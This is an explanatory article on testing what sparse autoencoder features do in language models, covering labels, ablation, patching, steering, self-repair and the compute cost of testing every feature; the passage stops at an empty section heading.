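# Testing what a learned feature does in a language model: causal intervention, its cost, and cheaper measures of importance

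## What a learned feature is and what is claimed about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its output. Training sets the billions of numbers in a large language model automatically, without anyone specifying what each one does. One widespread approach breaks the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a grammatical form or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers label the features and use the labels to explain, monitor or alter the model's behaviour.

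A feature's label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test directly by changing the feature while the model runs and watching the output. There are too many features and possible texts to run every such test, so researchers often rely on measures that need less computation and that they hope will predict the results. How good those measures are depends on what we take a label to mean, which requires some background on the model to explain.

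### How a language model produces a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary that this token comes next. Most current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure in a form that interpretability researchers still use. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. The residual stream at a position is the original vector plus everything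 the layers have added so far. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can also add a vector to the stream or subtract one from it.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. Writing z_t for the logit of token t, the model's probability for that token is

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of p(t). One run from text to logits is a forward pass.

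A forward pass produces tens of thousands of probabilities, so measuring how much a change inside the model altered them requires choosing a single number to track, called the output metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the common choices. The logit difference is the logit of a right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two. It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. The log-probability of the right answer does change in such cases, but it flattens out once the answer is nearly certain. Probability is the easiest metric to understand but also the easiest to misread, because the same change in a token's logit can have very different effects on its probability. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 50 percent to 88 percent, but raises one of 0.2 percent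 to only about 1.5 percent. Where metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that if the wrong answer starts out ahead, an edit that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

A backward pass runs the computation in reverse, from the output metric to the activations inside the model, and yields the gradient. The gradient gives, for each of those activations, the rate at which the metric would change if the activation moved slightly. With F for the metric, x for the residual stream at one position and δ for a small vector that someone adds to it,

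F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + δ · ∇F(x)

where ∇F(x) is the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. If the slope along some direction is 0.3, a push of 0.1 in that direction raises the metric by about 0.03. A push of 10 need not raise it by 3, because the slope itself changes along the way. One backward pass supplies the slopes for all the activations at once, which makes gradients attractive as a substitute for rerunning the model after every separate change.

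### The sparse autoencoder

A single neuron in a language model often activates in several unrelated contexts, which makes it a poor unit to study. The usual explanation is superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this as the model compressing a large number of concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so that each neuron helps represent many of them. On this view, the natural unit is a direction in activation space, which researchers must find.

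A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns them. It takes the vector x from one place in the model and processes it in two steps, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets negative values (and in some versions small positive ones) to zero. The result, a, is a much longer vector than x, and nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and a feature is active on a token when its activation there is above zero. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x. It multiplies each column of W_dec, called a feature's decoder direction, by that feature's activation, then sums the results and adds a constant vector.

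A feature thus has a reading side and a writing side, so Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define it as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector determines what it adds. A good description of one side may not fit the other.

Training pushes x̂ toward x while keeping few features active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, minimized

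‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and λ sets the price of activity. Nothing in this expression refers to meaning, or to what later layers do with x. That features often turn out to have a recognizable subject is an empirical finding, and whether they affect the output is a further question that the training objective leaves open.

The copy is also imperfect, and the difference e = x − x̂ is called the reconstruction error. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the largest with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The features therefore missed up to about a third of the variance. When the team altered a feature, they left e in place so that the run differed from a normal one only in that feature.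 Such a test can't show what the model computes from e. The dictionary also lacks features for some things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them.

### Where labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. The feature that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" is number 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary. They named it by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages on which the feature was most active. Nearly all of these mentioned the bridge. The feature was also active, but less strongly, on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

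Nobody can read passages for millions of features, so language models now write most labels. In a typical recent procedure, from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, and writes a one-sentence label. A different model then uses the label to try to distinguish up to 50 passages where the feature was active from 50 random passages where it was not. A harder version of this test draws the inactive passages from those where a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Some check of this kind is necessary because models that write explanations are prone to unfaithful ones, as *DECODE* (2026) points out.

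However, both the label and the check concern only the texts on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function".

### Three claims behind one label

Someone who speaks of the Golden Gate Bridge feature may mean that it is active when the text is about the bridge, that turning it up makes the model write about the bridge, or that it helped produce a particular answer. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

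The claim about activity has two parts, and both can be tested by observation alone. The first is that the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues tested this by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations per feature against the label, and the strongest activations all fitted it well. The second is that the feature is active when the concept is present. They found this harder to test because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept, so they made only a spot check, in which the bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. A feature can do well on the first part and very badly on the second. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on the usual kind of test but whose sensitivity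 to fresh text on the same subject was zero. For three of the eight, the way the new passages began may explain the zero.

To learn whether a feature pushes the output toward its label, researchers have to raise or lower the feature during a forward pass, which they call steering, and compare the outputs. Text that activates the feature cannot show this. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another of their features was active on bugs in several programming languages, but they noted that this alone showed nothing about behaviour. They got evidence about behaviour by turning the feature up on correct code, which made the model produce an error message.

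Steering with other features works less well. Arad and colleagues describe one that is active on the word "primary" in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though "hair" was not among the tokens that activated the feature most.

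*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what activates a feature with what the feature promotes, for 250 features of a small Gemma 2 model. An AI agent wrote a description of each, and both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features. In 70.7 percent of these, the two descriptions differed in meaning. Most of the differing descriptions were still closely related, as with a feature that was active on tourism and promoted Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. In 7 percent there was no established connection, as with a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The 70.7 percent figure depends on how a language model, with review by the researchers, judged whether two descriptions expressed the same concept. Even so, a label based on activating text seems to indicate the general subject of a feature's effect fairly well but the specific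 effect poorly.

Three kinds of evidence can suggest three different descriptions of one feature. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a feature in an OpenAI model. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments, the tokens it promoted included "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced incendiary, often violent rhetoric. The researchers named it "provocative", a label the activating texts alone would not have suggested.

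To show that a feature helped produce a particular output, a researcher needs evidence from the run that produced it. Steering is often the wrong test because it can switch on a feature that was inactive in that context. A feature with activation zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so it contributed nothing to the answer, even if steering it has a large effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a completion from features that did cause it. To identify features that did, a researcher removes what the feature added in that run (ablation), or replaces its value with one from another prompt (patching), and checks how the answer changes.

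Templeton and colleagues measured the effects of removing features on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most affected the prediction of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They then tried a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected completion is "Boston". Removing the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but removing the California feature had little effect. The team concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a feature's contribution to a given answer can't be inferred from a correct label alone.

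### What it means for a feature to be important

The California feature, then, is important for one question and unimportant for another, and the word means little until somebody fixes three things: the change to the feature, the output metric and the prompts. Given all three, the importance of a feature is

the average, over the prompts, of F(with the change) − F(without it)

where F is again the output metric. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, build their analysis on a quantity of this form.

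The intervention, the metric and the prompts can each change how important a feature appears. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, while raising the same feature on the same prompt may change the output substantially. Subtracting the logit of "Albany" in the metric cancels the influence of any feature that raises the logits of city names in general. When Templeton and colleagues used other comparison tokens, features related to trivia questions or places became more prominent, and they suspect that these features lead the model to name a city at all. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, intervened on whole layers of GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important with probability as the metric than with logit difference. Results hold only for the prompts used, and Heimersheim and Nanda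 stress that patching supports no statement about the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

Researchers who report the "effect" of a feature have made these choices in quite different ways.

| Work | Change to the feature | Output metric | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Set to zero at one token position | Logit difference between two completions | A single prompt at a time |
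| Guo and colleagues | Set to zero at every position after the first | Log-probability of the answer, standardized within each task | Sets of prompts from eleven tasks |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Replace the activation along the decoder direction with its average | Log-loss (negative log-probability) of a whole completion | Prompts that yield both good and bad completions |
| Liu and Deng | Set to zero | Logit of the token most closely tied to the feature | The text that activates the feature most |
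| Arad and colleagues | Raise far above normal levels | Probability and rank of the tokens the feature promotes | One neutral phrase, "In my experience," |

A feature could rank near the top in the last row and have no effect in the first because it was inactive on the prompt Templeton and colleagues used, and both results would be correct.

Effects also have a sign. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey, and removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. If a feature helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it matters on every prompt. A ranking by importance therefore also depends on whether researchers drop the sign, and whether they do so before or after averaging.

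## How intervening on a feature tests what it does

An active feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Ablation, patching and steering all change the size of that addition, and they differ in where the new size comes from. If a feature with decoder direction d has activation a on some token, and a researcher wants it to have the value a′ instead, the edit consists of adding

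(a′ − a) d

to the residual stream at that token and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

### Ablation and the measured effect

Zero ablation sets a′ to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over some reference texts. A sparse feature averages close to zero over ordinary text, so the two ablations are nearly the same there, but they may differ when the reference texts are prompts for a single task. Suppose a feature has activation 5 on the current prompt and averages 4 over similar prompts. Zero ablation subtracts five units of the decoder direction, which tests the effect of all the feature's activity on this prompt. Mean ablation subtracts one unit, which tests only the effect of the activity above the average.

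With H for the activations at all token positions and Δ(H) for the edit, which may cover several positions, the average change in the output metric F becomes, in the notation of Guo and colleagues,

measured effect = average over prompts of [F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)]

The edit in an ablation depends on how active the feature was on each prompt, whereas steering always adds the same multiple of d. Where the feature was inactive, zero ablation contributes nothing to the average effect, but mean ablation turns the feature on at its average value and may change the output. With this sign convention, a negative effect of zero ablation means the feature had been raising the metric.

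If a researcher passed on only the decoder's output after the edit, the run would also lose the reconstruction error e. Adding e back leaves the edit as the only change:

x̂ + (a′ − a) d + e = x + (a′ − a) d

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, solved the same problem differently when they tested single features. They left e out of both runs and compared one with the feature to one without it. This also isolates the feature, but the model's later layers receive a slightly wrong input. Keeping e has a drawback too, because if the dictionary captured only part of a concept, the rest may be in e and remain after the ablation. The test therefore measures the importance of the feature, which may be less than the importance of the concept in its label.

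### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes a′ from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, stores one internal value, and inserts it while the model runs on the second. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the value is involved in retrieving the landmark's location.

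In this example, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, and the researcher inserts a value from its run into the contrasting run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it shows which values are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. The reverse, which they call noising, inserts a contrasting value into the clean run and shows which values are necessary to maintain that behaviour.

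Noising and denoising can give different results for the same feature. Suppose that two features both indicate that the landmark is in France, and that the later layers need only one of them. Replacing either one in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other still provides the information, so noising detects neither. Inserting either one into the contrasting run produces "Paris", so denoising detects both. If the later layers need both features, noising either one changes the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

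Whether a feature counts as "necessary" or "sufficient" also depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here call for the name of a city, so a feature that makes the model name some city has about the same value in both runs. Swapping it has little effect in either direction, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Zero ablation could detect such a feature. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers all three tests and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair exists.

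In steering, the researcher chooses a′ freely and so can switch on a feature that was inactive. This makes steering better suited to controlling the model than to explaining an answer it has already given.

### Why observation cannot replace the test

Interventions are necessary because we can't always predict what an edit will do from a record of activations and outputs. Guo and colleagues give a small example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and on every prompt both equal the same number X. The model's output is the second coordinate, so F(x) = x₂.

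In recorded data, the first coordinate and the output are perfectly correlated. The regression slope is cov(X, X)/Var(X) = 1, which suggests that raising the first coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. The actual effect is zero, because the model never uses the first coordinate.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Every observed activation lies on the line x₁ = x₂, and on that line the functions

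F_t(x) = x₂ + t (x₁ − x₂)

all give the same output, whatever the number t. If t is 0, this is the model just described. If t is 1, it is a model that reads only the first coordinate. Adding 1 to the first coordinate changes the output by t, so the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The general result in Guo and colleagues has the same structure. Let V be the set of all directions that can be built from differences between observed activations. Pick a vector ζ at right angles to V and any observed activation x₀, and define

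F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so F and F_ζ produce identical data. But under an intervention with average edit ū, their effects differ by ū · ζ. Unless ū lies in V, ζ can be chosen to produce any effect. Two models can therefore have the same recorded activations and outputs and still respond differently to an edit. This result applies to every statistic calculated from such records, including correlations, differences between group averages, significance tests and linear probes (simple models that predict the output from activations).

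The proposition no longer applies if a body of text is large enough to vary the activations in every direction, leaving nothing outside V. Small sets of prompts can't do this, because n prompts span at most n − 1 directions in a space with thousands. In the small groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues analyzed, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed span. Even with enough text to cover every direction, if two coordinates almost always move together, the data provide very little evidence about the effect of moving one alone.

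A better objection is that interpretability researchers have the model's weights, so they don't need to guess which of many possible functions it computes. Guo and colleagues agree, and use gradients to supply the missing slopes. But a gradient already describes how the output would respond to a change. The proposition only rules out inferring that response from the model's observed behavior.

### A test against known features

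Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) therefore built a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input is zero 95 percent of the time, and some count more than others in the training objective. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well.

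Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 learned features on the 8-dimensional activations. One keeps the 4 largest feature activations on each input and works well, while another keeps 13 and is deliberately poor. Bal matched each true feature to the learned feature whose decoder direction was closest to it, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more as a match. Many evaluations of autoencoders use a similar standard. By this standard, the good autoencoder recovered all 22 true features.

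Bal then ran two interventions on each pair. For ablation, Bal presented inputs containing only the true feature, set the learned feature to zero, and divided the drop in the matching output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 would mean that ablation changed the matching output about as much as the others. For steering, Bal presented inputs without the true feature, switched the learned feature on, and divided the rise in the matching output by the average change in the others.

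Ablating the learned feature had an effect in most matches. The median ablation ratio was about 134 in the good autoencoder and about 68 in the poor one. But 2 of the 22 matches in the good autoencoder had no ablation effect, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, because the learned feature was never active when the true feature was present. In the poor autoencoder, 18 true features passed the 0.90 bar, and 3 of those matches were inert for the same reason. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, "up to 77%", which comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 pairs in the poor autoencoder, whether or not they passed the bar. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it. The later run's rates of 9 and 17 percent are a better guide to how often a match that passes the bar is inert.

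The perfect but inert matches arose because the toy network had stored some true features in pairs, along the same line but pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one feature for each line, and its encoder lets only positive values through. One learned feature was active on every input containing true feature 1, with an ablation ratio of 535, but never on inputs containing true feature 8, which points the other way. When Bal steered with a negative multiple of the learned feature's decoder direction, the output for feature 8 still rose, with a ratio of 310. In all five such cases across the two autoencoders, ablation had exactly zero effect, while steering worked very precisely.

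This mismatch is partly due to the matching rule, since a rule that took account of sign would never have paired that learned feature with feature 8. The experiment is also tiny, with one training run per autoencoder. Still, it leaves little doubt that ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same direction, and that both results can be right. Bal also tried the procedure on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only 7 concepts matched a feature, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matches was with a feature that was never active.

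### Whether the effect is the same in every context

Editing a feature always adds the same decoder direction, but the later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt, so the effect can vary. To measure how much it varies, Hoang and colleagues took features from three types of sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in every logit in the vocabulary, which gave one vector per context. If removing a feature always had the same effect, its vectors would all point the same way.

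Almost none of the features had effects that shared a single direction. One group of features came from a task about which country a city is in, where the model draws on facts it learned in training. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough data to analyze, 25 had effects that shared a single direction. About 19 percent had some simpler structure, usually a spread over several directions, and most of the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the categories. The second group was 239 features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of these had effects that shared a single direction.

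These results depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for each category, and they come from one layer of one fairly small model. A feature can also be important even if its effects vary between prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects differ even though it does the same job in both. Whether a test can detect this depends on the metric. Removing the feature may lower the log-probability of the right answer in every prompt, while hardly changing the logit of any fixed token on average. The results are more discouraging for steering, because a fixed push that works in one context is little evidence that it will work in another.

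### Baseline, dose and unnatural activations

Researchers treat intervention as the reference against which they judge cheaper measures, so its own weaknesses matter. One is that the answer depends on what replaces the feature's value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on a common scale. They consider pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component has the value a on the prompt being tested and a* on its partner, a replacement value v corresponds to the dose

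λ = 2(m − v)/(a* − a), with m = (a + a*)/2

Leaving the component alone gives a dose of λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's value gives −1. Suppose the component has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the −1 from swapping in the false statement's value. If the partner's value were 5 instead of 2, setting the component to zero would give a dose of −11. Setting a component to zero on every prompt can therefore give very different doses, even though the experimenter may believe that each prompt received the same treatment. Mean ablation sets the component near the midpoint on average but not for each pair, and the dose from using a random prompt's value depends on which prompt is chosen.

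Researchers can manage an effect's dependence on dose by choosing doses that keep the edit within the range of values that the prompts themselves produce. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues varied the one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's true-or-false verdict, and measured how the contributions of later components responded. The responses were nearly linear between λ = −1 and λ = 1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Outside this range of λ, the responses levelled off.

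Edits outside that range are also harder to interpret, because the later layers never learned to handle such activations and their response may not reflect how the model normally works. *reward-lens* describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. This problem is serious when zeroing a whole layer, less so for a sparse feature, which is already at zero on most tokens, and worst when steering at many times a feature's maximum activation.

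Patching with values from real prompts reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. In the example of the two equal coordinates, editing only one produces an activation that no prompt would. Any test that separates two things that always occur together has to create a situation in which they don't. The sensible precaution is to keep edits small enough to be plausible and to check that the conclusion holds with a different baseline.

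### Self-repair

If later layers make up for whatever a researcher removes, ablation will understate the importance of the removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the total effect of each replacement with its direct effect. The total effect, which ablation ordinarily measures, is the change in the top token's logit when all later layers can respond to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when everything later keeps its original value.

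In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer could spoil the work of later ones. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same phenomenon for single attention heads across ordinary training text, though the repair was imperfect and noisy. Self-repair also tends to shrink the measured effect of components that other measures rate as critical, so ablation can produce false negatives where they matter most.

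The total effect correctly measures what would happen without the component, including any compensation. To learn what the component contributed in the intact run, a researcher can also measure the direct effect, though this leaves out everything the component does through later layers.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and dispute that anything gets repaired. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those responded in opposition. These 52 already opposed the verdict in the untouched model, and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal they opposed. On this view, ablation reduces opposition that was already there rather than activating a backup, and the measured effect reflects how the model ordinarily works. The evidence is good for the task they studied, but they studied only one task, with a one-word answer. They also chose directions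 that write words related to truth, so the high share of opposing ones may not be typical. None of these experiments used features from a sparse autoencoder, and how much self-repair follows the removal of a single feature remains largely unmeasured.

### Features that matter only together

Redundancy within a layer can hide a feature's effect, as self-repair does, but without any response from later layers. If the output depends on the larger of two activations and the two are equal, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both changes the output a lot. Testing one feature at a time would therefore rate both as irrelevant. Ahmad and colleagues found a mild version of this in models where two neurons carried the verdict. At low doses, changing both neurons together moved later components by more than the sum of the separate changes, apparently because the unchanged neuron kept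 supplying part of the signal when only one was changed.

Researchers can respond by ablating sets of features. Hoang and colleagues selected 9 features that were active in nearly all examples of a task in which the model learns from the prompt which label goes with which words. They considered only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing all 9 features together cut it to 18.4 percent. Removing 9 other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left it at 93.6 percent on average over 20 random draws. This is convincing evidence about the set, but it doesn't show that each of the 9 features was needed. Finding the right set is also hard, because the number of possible sets grows far faster than the number of features.

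### The dispute over misleading directions

The objections so far concern effects that a test misses or distorts. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching can also find an effect in the wrong place. When researchers patch along a direction v (of length 1) instead of replacing a whole activation, they add

(p_A − p_B) v

to the activation on prompt B, where p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on the two prompts extend along v. Now suppose v is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second would affect the output, but it has the same value on both prompts, so it plays no part in distinguishing them. If the prompts differ by 2 along the first direction, then p_A − p_B = √2, and the patch moves the activation by 1 along each of the two. The output changes because of the second direction,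 which neither prompt would have moved. The patch looks like a discovery of where the model stores the distinction, when it has in fact opened a route the model wasn't using.

A case of this occurred in a task where the model must identify who receives an object in a sentence. A training procedure searched for a direction with the desired effect and found one in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task.

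Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under it, so the method would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

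Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give some support to that last point in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. In one small model judging film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did, so the rest must have moved it back by about twice the whole activation's effect. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Their simple remedy is to patch the whole activation at the same place and treat anything beyond its effect as a product of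 the method.

Features from a sparse autoencoder are less exposed to this problem than directions trained for their effect, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the model's output. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches to the residual stream, where many sparse autoencoders are trained, less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP. But someone who tests thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect has also selected for effect, and should confirm the result on fresh prompts.

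### What a positive and a null result establish

A positive result is evidence that the later layers respond to the feature's decoder direction, at the strength and on the prompts tested. It doesn't confirm the feature's label, since a mislabeled feature can also have a large effect. Only an ablation or patch with values from real runs gives evidence about what the model does without the intervention.

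A null result is harder to interpret. The first and easiest check is whether the feature was active. If it was, the mean used as a baseline may have been close to the feature's actual value, positive and negative effects may have cancelled across prompts, or the metric may not have captured the change. The next explanations to consider are redundancy and compensation, which only further interventions can rule out.

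| Test | If the output changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | The feature's activity, or its departure from the average, contributed to this output | The feature may have been inactive or redundant, or later layers may have compensated |
| Contrasting value into the clean run | The clean value was necessary, given the rest of the clean run | Both prompts may share the value, or another feature may be enough |
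| Clean value into the contrasting run | The clean value is sufficient, given what the prompts share | Both prompts may share the value, or the feature may work only together with others |
| Steering | The direction can move the output this way in this context | A different strength, context or metric might still show an effect |

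## What it would cost to test every feature

Ablating one feature on one prompt takes one forward pass, which lasts a fraction of a second in a medium-sized model. A full survey repeats that pass for every feature, on enough prompts to give a stable average and sometimes at several strengths. These numbers multiply, so the total is roughly

cost = K × P × N × D × (T × c + g)

K is the number of features, and P is the number of token positions at which the researcher tests each feature separately (1 if the edit covers all positions at once). N is the number of prompts, and D is the number of edit strengths, or doses. T is the number of tokens the model generates after each edit, c is the cost of a forward pass, and g is the cost of grading one output. If the researcher only measures the probability of the next token, T is 1 and g is nearly zero. The formula somewhat overestimates the cost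 of long outputs, because the first pass processes the whole prompt but each later pass processes only the newest token.

Testing how a feature affects what a model writes also requires a way to grade the text. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) ablated features in models that write reports on chest X-rays and used a separate 7-billion-parameter language model to count the errors in each report. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered features to make models refuse more requests and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A phrase search takes almost no compute, but in a check on 160 completions it caught only 46 of the 80 refusals that an independent judge found.

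### Why each edit needs its own run

Removing a feature at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Because those layers are nonlinear, a researcher can't use the effect of removing one feature to calculate the effect of removing another. Removing both in the same run gives only their joint effect. Measuring the separate effects of K features therefore requires running the later layers K times.

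Gradients avoid a separate model run for each feature because the same backward pass serves them all. It computes the gradient of the output metric, ∇F(x), at the layer where the features' outputs are added. The slope of the metric along feature i's decoder direction, d_i, is then d_i · ∇F(x). A dictionary of 2 million features needs 2 million of these dot products but no further runs of the model. Multiplying each slope by the size of the intended edit estimates the edit's effect, which is the idea behind attribution patching.

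Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every patch between two prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, says a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads separately at every position of a 100-token prompt, which takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then split up only the heads that matter. But the gap widens with the number of components. Sun (2025) says in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that exact patching of k components on n prompts needs on the order of n × k passes, while the gradient method needs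 on the order of n.

### Two worked examples

Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a sparse autoencoder with 2 million features. Ablating each feature once on a single prompt would take 2 million forward passes. One of their case studies compared 35 pairs of good and bad completions, and covering all 70 would take 140 million passes. They also define the effect separately for each token position, which would bring the total to 14 billion for prompts of 100 tokens. They say the exact calculation would take too much computation, so they use gradients to choose 100 features. Only these get the steering test, in which the model writes many completions and GPT-5 grades them.

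Steering takes more compute per feature because the model has to generate text at several doses. Khan and colleagues used 8 non-zero doses and 100 prompts, or 800 steered completions per feature. Their dictionaries had between 16,384 and 131,072 features, but they filtered these and steered only 75 to 300 in each experiment.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how language models answer causal questions, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model processing one prompt at a time takes about 0.4 seconds to generate a 32-token completion. We can use this speed to convert completions into time.

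| Features steered | Completions | Time on one GPU at 0.4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 240,000 | 27 hours |
| 16,384 | 13 million | 2 months |
| 131,072 | 105 million | 16 months |

These times are rough. Processing many prompts together would shorten them considerably, and longer completions would lengthen them. A 72-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs takes eight times as long, at 3.2 seconds per completion, according to the same source.

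Testing at every token position multiplies the number of forward passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, and each would need its own forward pass. Testing a dictionary of 2 million features separately at every position of the same prompt would need about 2 billion passes.

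### Savings that leave the results exact

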